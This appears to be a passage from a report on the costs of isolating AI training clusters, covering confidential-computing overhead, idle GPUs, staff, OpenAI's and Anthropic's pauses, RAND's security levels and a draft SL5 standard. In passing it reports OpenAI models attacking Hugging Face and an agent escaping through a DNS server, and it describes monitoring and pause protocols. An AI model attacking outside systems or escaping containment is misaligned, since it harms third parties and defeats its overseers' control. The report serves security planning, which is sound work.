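The overhead could be much higher there, because without GPUDirect RDMA, weight changes have to pass through the CPU at each end. Suppose the hospital used two servers with one B200 each and divided the 64 notes between them. Each GPU would spend 1.8 seconds on arithmetic and send 16 gigabytes. A direct 400-gigabit network connection could carry that in 0.32 seconds, but just copying it from GPU to CPU in confidential mode would take about 1.3 seconds at the speed Yin and Wang measured. If nothing overlapped, the step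 would grow from 2.1 to at least 3.1 seconds, an overhead of nearly 50%, before counting encryption for the network or the copy into the second GPU.

Training speed also depends on this path in ordinary clusters. Red Hat (2025) trained a model on several servers with H100s and got three times the throughput after replacing a virtual network connection with one that gave the job more direct access to the adapter. Adding RDMA brought only a marginal further gain for that model. A job with modest traffic may therefore lose little speed without GPUDirect RDMA. The loss could be larger with confidential computing, though, because the CPUs then have to decrypt and re-encrypt everything on the way, and Red Hat's test didn't include that work.

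A buyer who needs more than one server should run a short test on artificial data, using the same model, batch size and number of servers as the real job, and compare step times with confidential computing on and off. Larger batches and less frequent sharing will probably reduce the slowdown even more across servers than they do within one.

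## What isolation costs in time, staff and hardware at large scale

Slower computation is the easiest effect of isolation to measure. A large organisation also has GPUs that sit idle after it splits a cluster into closed zones, needs engineers and reviewers to run the controls, and faces slower research and delayed training runs. For an AI company, slower research and delayed runs probably matter most, and they are the hardest to price.

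### A 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a company rents 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour and trains a model for 90 days. The bill is 10,000 × $2 × 24 × 90, or $43.2 million. The table shows estimates of what each kind of cost would add. The 13% overhead comes from a measurement, but the other inputs are assumptions.

| Cost | Assumption | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slower computation | 13% overhead from confidential computing | $5.6 million |
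| Idle GPUs | Four closed zones instead of one shared cluster | $5.4 million |
| Staff | 25 engineers and reviewers at $400,000 a year each | $2.5 million |
| Slower research | 200 researchers, also at $400,000, each lose half an hour a day | $1.2 million |
| Delayed run | Every GPU sits idle for two weeks | $6.7 million |

Asad and Grunseid's 13% overhead figure comes from a single server with eight GPUs. The company would need 1,250 such servers, and traffic between them could make the real overhead much higher. At 13%, the run would take nearly 12 days longer. Blocking outbound traffic adds almost no time to a training step.

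The cost of idle GPUs depends on how much each team's needs vary. Suppose four teams each need 1,500 GPUs on half their days and 3,500 on the other half. If each team has its own closed zone of 2,500 GPUs, it leaves 1,000 idle on a quiet day and runs short on a busy one. On average, 2,000 of the 10,000 GPUs are idle. In a shared cluster, busy teams can use the GPUs that quiet teams don't need, and the average falls to 750. The extra 1,250 idle GPUs in the closed zones cost $5.4 million over 90 days. The gap shrinks if work can wait for a quiet day, or if administrators can wipe servers and move them between zones.

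Using a smaller cluster doesn't reduce staff costs. The hospital's 288 GPU-hours of training cost $576 at the same price, and a 13% overhead adds $75. An hour of one reviewer's time could cost more than that. For a small organisation, the number of people its controls need therefore matters more than how much they slow the GPUs.

Salaries paid while researchers wait understate the harm from slower research, because they often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. If each experiment takes two days, a researcher can run 45 in a row in 90 days. If each also waits a day for someone to approve new code, the researcher can run only 30. A report on GPU use wouldn't show this loss, because the GPUs can stay busy with other people's jobs.

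The $6.7 million loss from a two-week delay is a worst case. If the company finds other useful work for 80% of the paused GPUs, the loss falls to $1.3 million. The rows can't simply be added up, because a company that gives the whole cluster to one run has no reason to split it into zones.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI tightened isolation while research was under way after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to the company's August account. It stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored code execution fairly quickly in a more restricted form, and staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

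OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. On 18 August, many workloads involving the then-unreleased model Astra had yet to be moved to more secure systems. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure in dollars or GPU-hours.

Isolation accounts for only part of the two weeks. OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring and strengthen its research systems, and it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before it started the largest run. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's safety policy also committed it to pause development once a model reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached that level.

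Monitoring also takes computing power. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, with large differences between workloads. In a training run, that percentage applies only to the inference part. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts at a task, which is inference, and then learns from them. If inference took up half of the 10,000-GPU run, monitoring would add about 10%, or $4.3 million. The hospital's fine-tuning job generates no text during training, so it would avoid nearly all of this cost.

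False alarms can add to the cost. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't rule out a real breach within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. At the example's price of $2 per GPU-hour, pausing 10,000 GPUs for two hours would cost $40,000.

OpenAI paused work a second time in September because an agent had escaped through a DNS server. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by 23 October the company had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. OpenAI has also released GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least some of the Astra work met the new requirements. It is unclear whether the large run put on hold in August has started.

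### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the time is for both security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. He didn't say how much of it was for each purpose, so it doesn't show how much time isolation alone takes.

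Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to other projects, including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). At the $400,000 salary assumed above, paying 100 people for six weeks costs $4.6 million. Anthropic would have paid them anyway, but it lost the frontier work they would have done in that time.

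A six-week delay to one training run may set a company back by less than six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees. In the AI forecasting model of his group, the AI Futures Project, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Other research continues during the pause, so the run can presumably start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The estimate is uncertain because many of the model's inputs are.

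### RAND's five security levels

How much isolation a company needs depends on which attackers it wants to stop. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main controls it adds |
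|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
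| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND's overview of the security levels gives no cost figures, but it says that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, and that SL4 requires giving up much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Many organisations already have much of what the lower levels require. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the work could take years. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported a figure of up to five years in its account of the study. One of the slow parts is developing hardware that keeps weights encrypted but can decrypt them for processing.

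The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 and much less on the higher levels. Some thought SL3's controls would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nearly all saw confidential computing as an important next step, but that was before researchers began breaking its attestation with cheap circuit boards in 2025.

The levels are designed to protect model weights, so a hospital can't use them unchanged for patient records. For example, SL4's hardware limits on output do little to protect files as small as clinical notes.

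AI companies want to protect their training methods and design knowledge as well as their model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scheme to these methods and knowledge, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Someone can pass on a method in a short conversation, so protecting methods could mean restricting what researchers tell each other. That would probably slow research more than securing the weights does. RAND leaves each organisation to decide which methods are worth protecting.

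### What the highest level would take to build

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the most detailed plan so far for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the plan, a company would prepare the slow parts in advance so that it could switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding to.

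The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main defence is a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the most sensitive weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", where only tested and signed code can run. Each enclave must fit in a single building, and its rooms need continuous barriers in the walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and double-doored entrances that admit only authorised people. Two authorised people must be present at all times, even for a repair that one technician could do alone.

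The one-building rule could make some training runs impossible. The draft caps how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. If a training step takes ten seconds, GPUs on one network combine their weight changes 8,640 times a day, while two sites that exchange disks might do so once a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may make training across several sites infeasible, and ask for other approaches.

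The draft requires GPUs that can keep the host out of their memory without relying on the server's CPU. NVIDIA's Blackwell can't do this. New hardware features also take years to develop, so a company has to ask for them long before it needs them.

The only public estimate of the total cost is a rough one from Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he says that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. This figure appears to cover whole data centres, which would be expensive even without the extra security, so it doesn't show how much the security would add. Nevo proposes that the US government first build small pilot sites that can run finished models but not pretrain new ones.

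### Isolate early, or keep research fast?

Thiergart and colleagues argue for starting now because a company can't add shielded buildings or new chip features at short notice. Construction and chip-design times support their argument. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, though they may not agree with all of it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies should use slowdowns to put "serious preventative controls" in place, which still seemed to him to be missing.

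OpenAI's experience in August is the best practical example in favor of building in strong isolation from the start, since tightening isolation on a working system stopped research for weeks. But the company was also responding to a new model's abilities, so stronger early isolation might not have prevented the whole pause.

Experts interviewed for RAND's report, which doesn't name who held which view, disagreed about how tightly to restrict access to model weights. Some said that securing the weights required limiting access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold weights. Some said the limits would barely affect legitimate work, and others said they would severely harm it without stopping theft. None of these judgements was backed by measurements.

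Competition is the other main argument against moving first. Nevo, who supports SL5, accepts that a company that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI development to slow down but calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Three months later Anthropic announced its own delay, which suggests that its earlier confidence didn't extend to training the next generation of models.

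Nevo answers the speed objection by proposing to build strong protection early without necessarily turning it on. He argues that having the option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. This slightly understates the effect, because building the protection takes engineers away from other work, as Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people illustrates. But it is useful to distinguish building protection from turning it on. If confidential computing adds 13% to training time, four 90-day runs in a row take 47 days longer, which is more than three two-week pauses. A company that leaves it on all year just to avoid one such pause therefore loses time overall.

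The comparison changes if the danger is theft, because a company can make up for two lost weeks but can't recover stolen weights. It also changes for controls that barely slow training, such as a short allowlist or a sandbox for untrusted code. These are little burden once they work, and adding them later can mean stopping every job that depends on the old setup. The hospital has no jobs running yet, so it can install them now without interrupting anything.

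Strict isolation can also slow safety research. Researchers who study how a model works internally need direct access to its weights, so under the SL5 draft their code has to run inside an enclave. The draft bans interactive coding there, so researchers must get new code tested and signed before trying even a slightly different measurement. They could develop the method on a smaller, less sensitive model outside the enclave and bring in only the finished version, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new systems first, which limited the harm but also suggests that some of that work had been waiting.

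Neither side has published a direct measurement of how much isolation slows research. OpenAI may be well placed to do so. It moved its workloads one at a time, so it could compare how many experiments each team finished in the months before and after moving.
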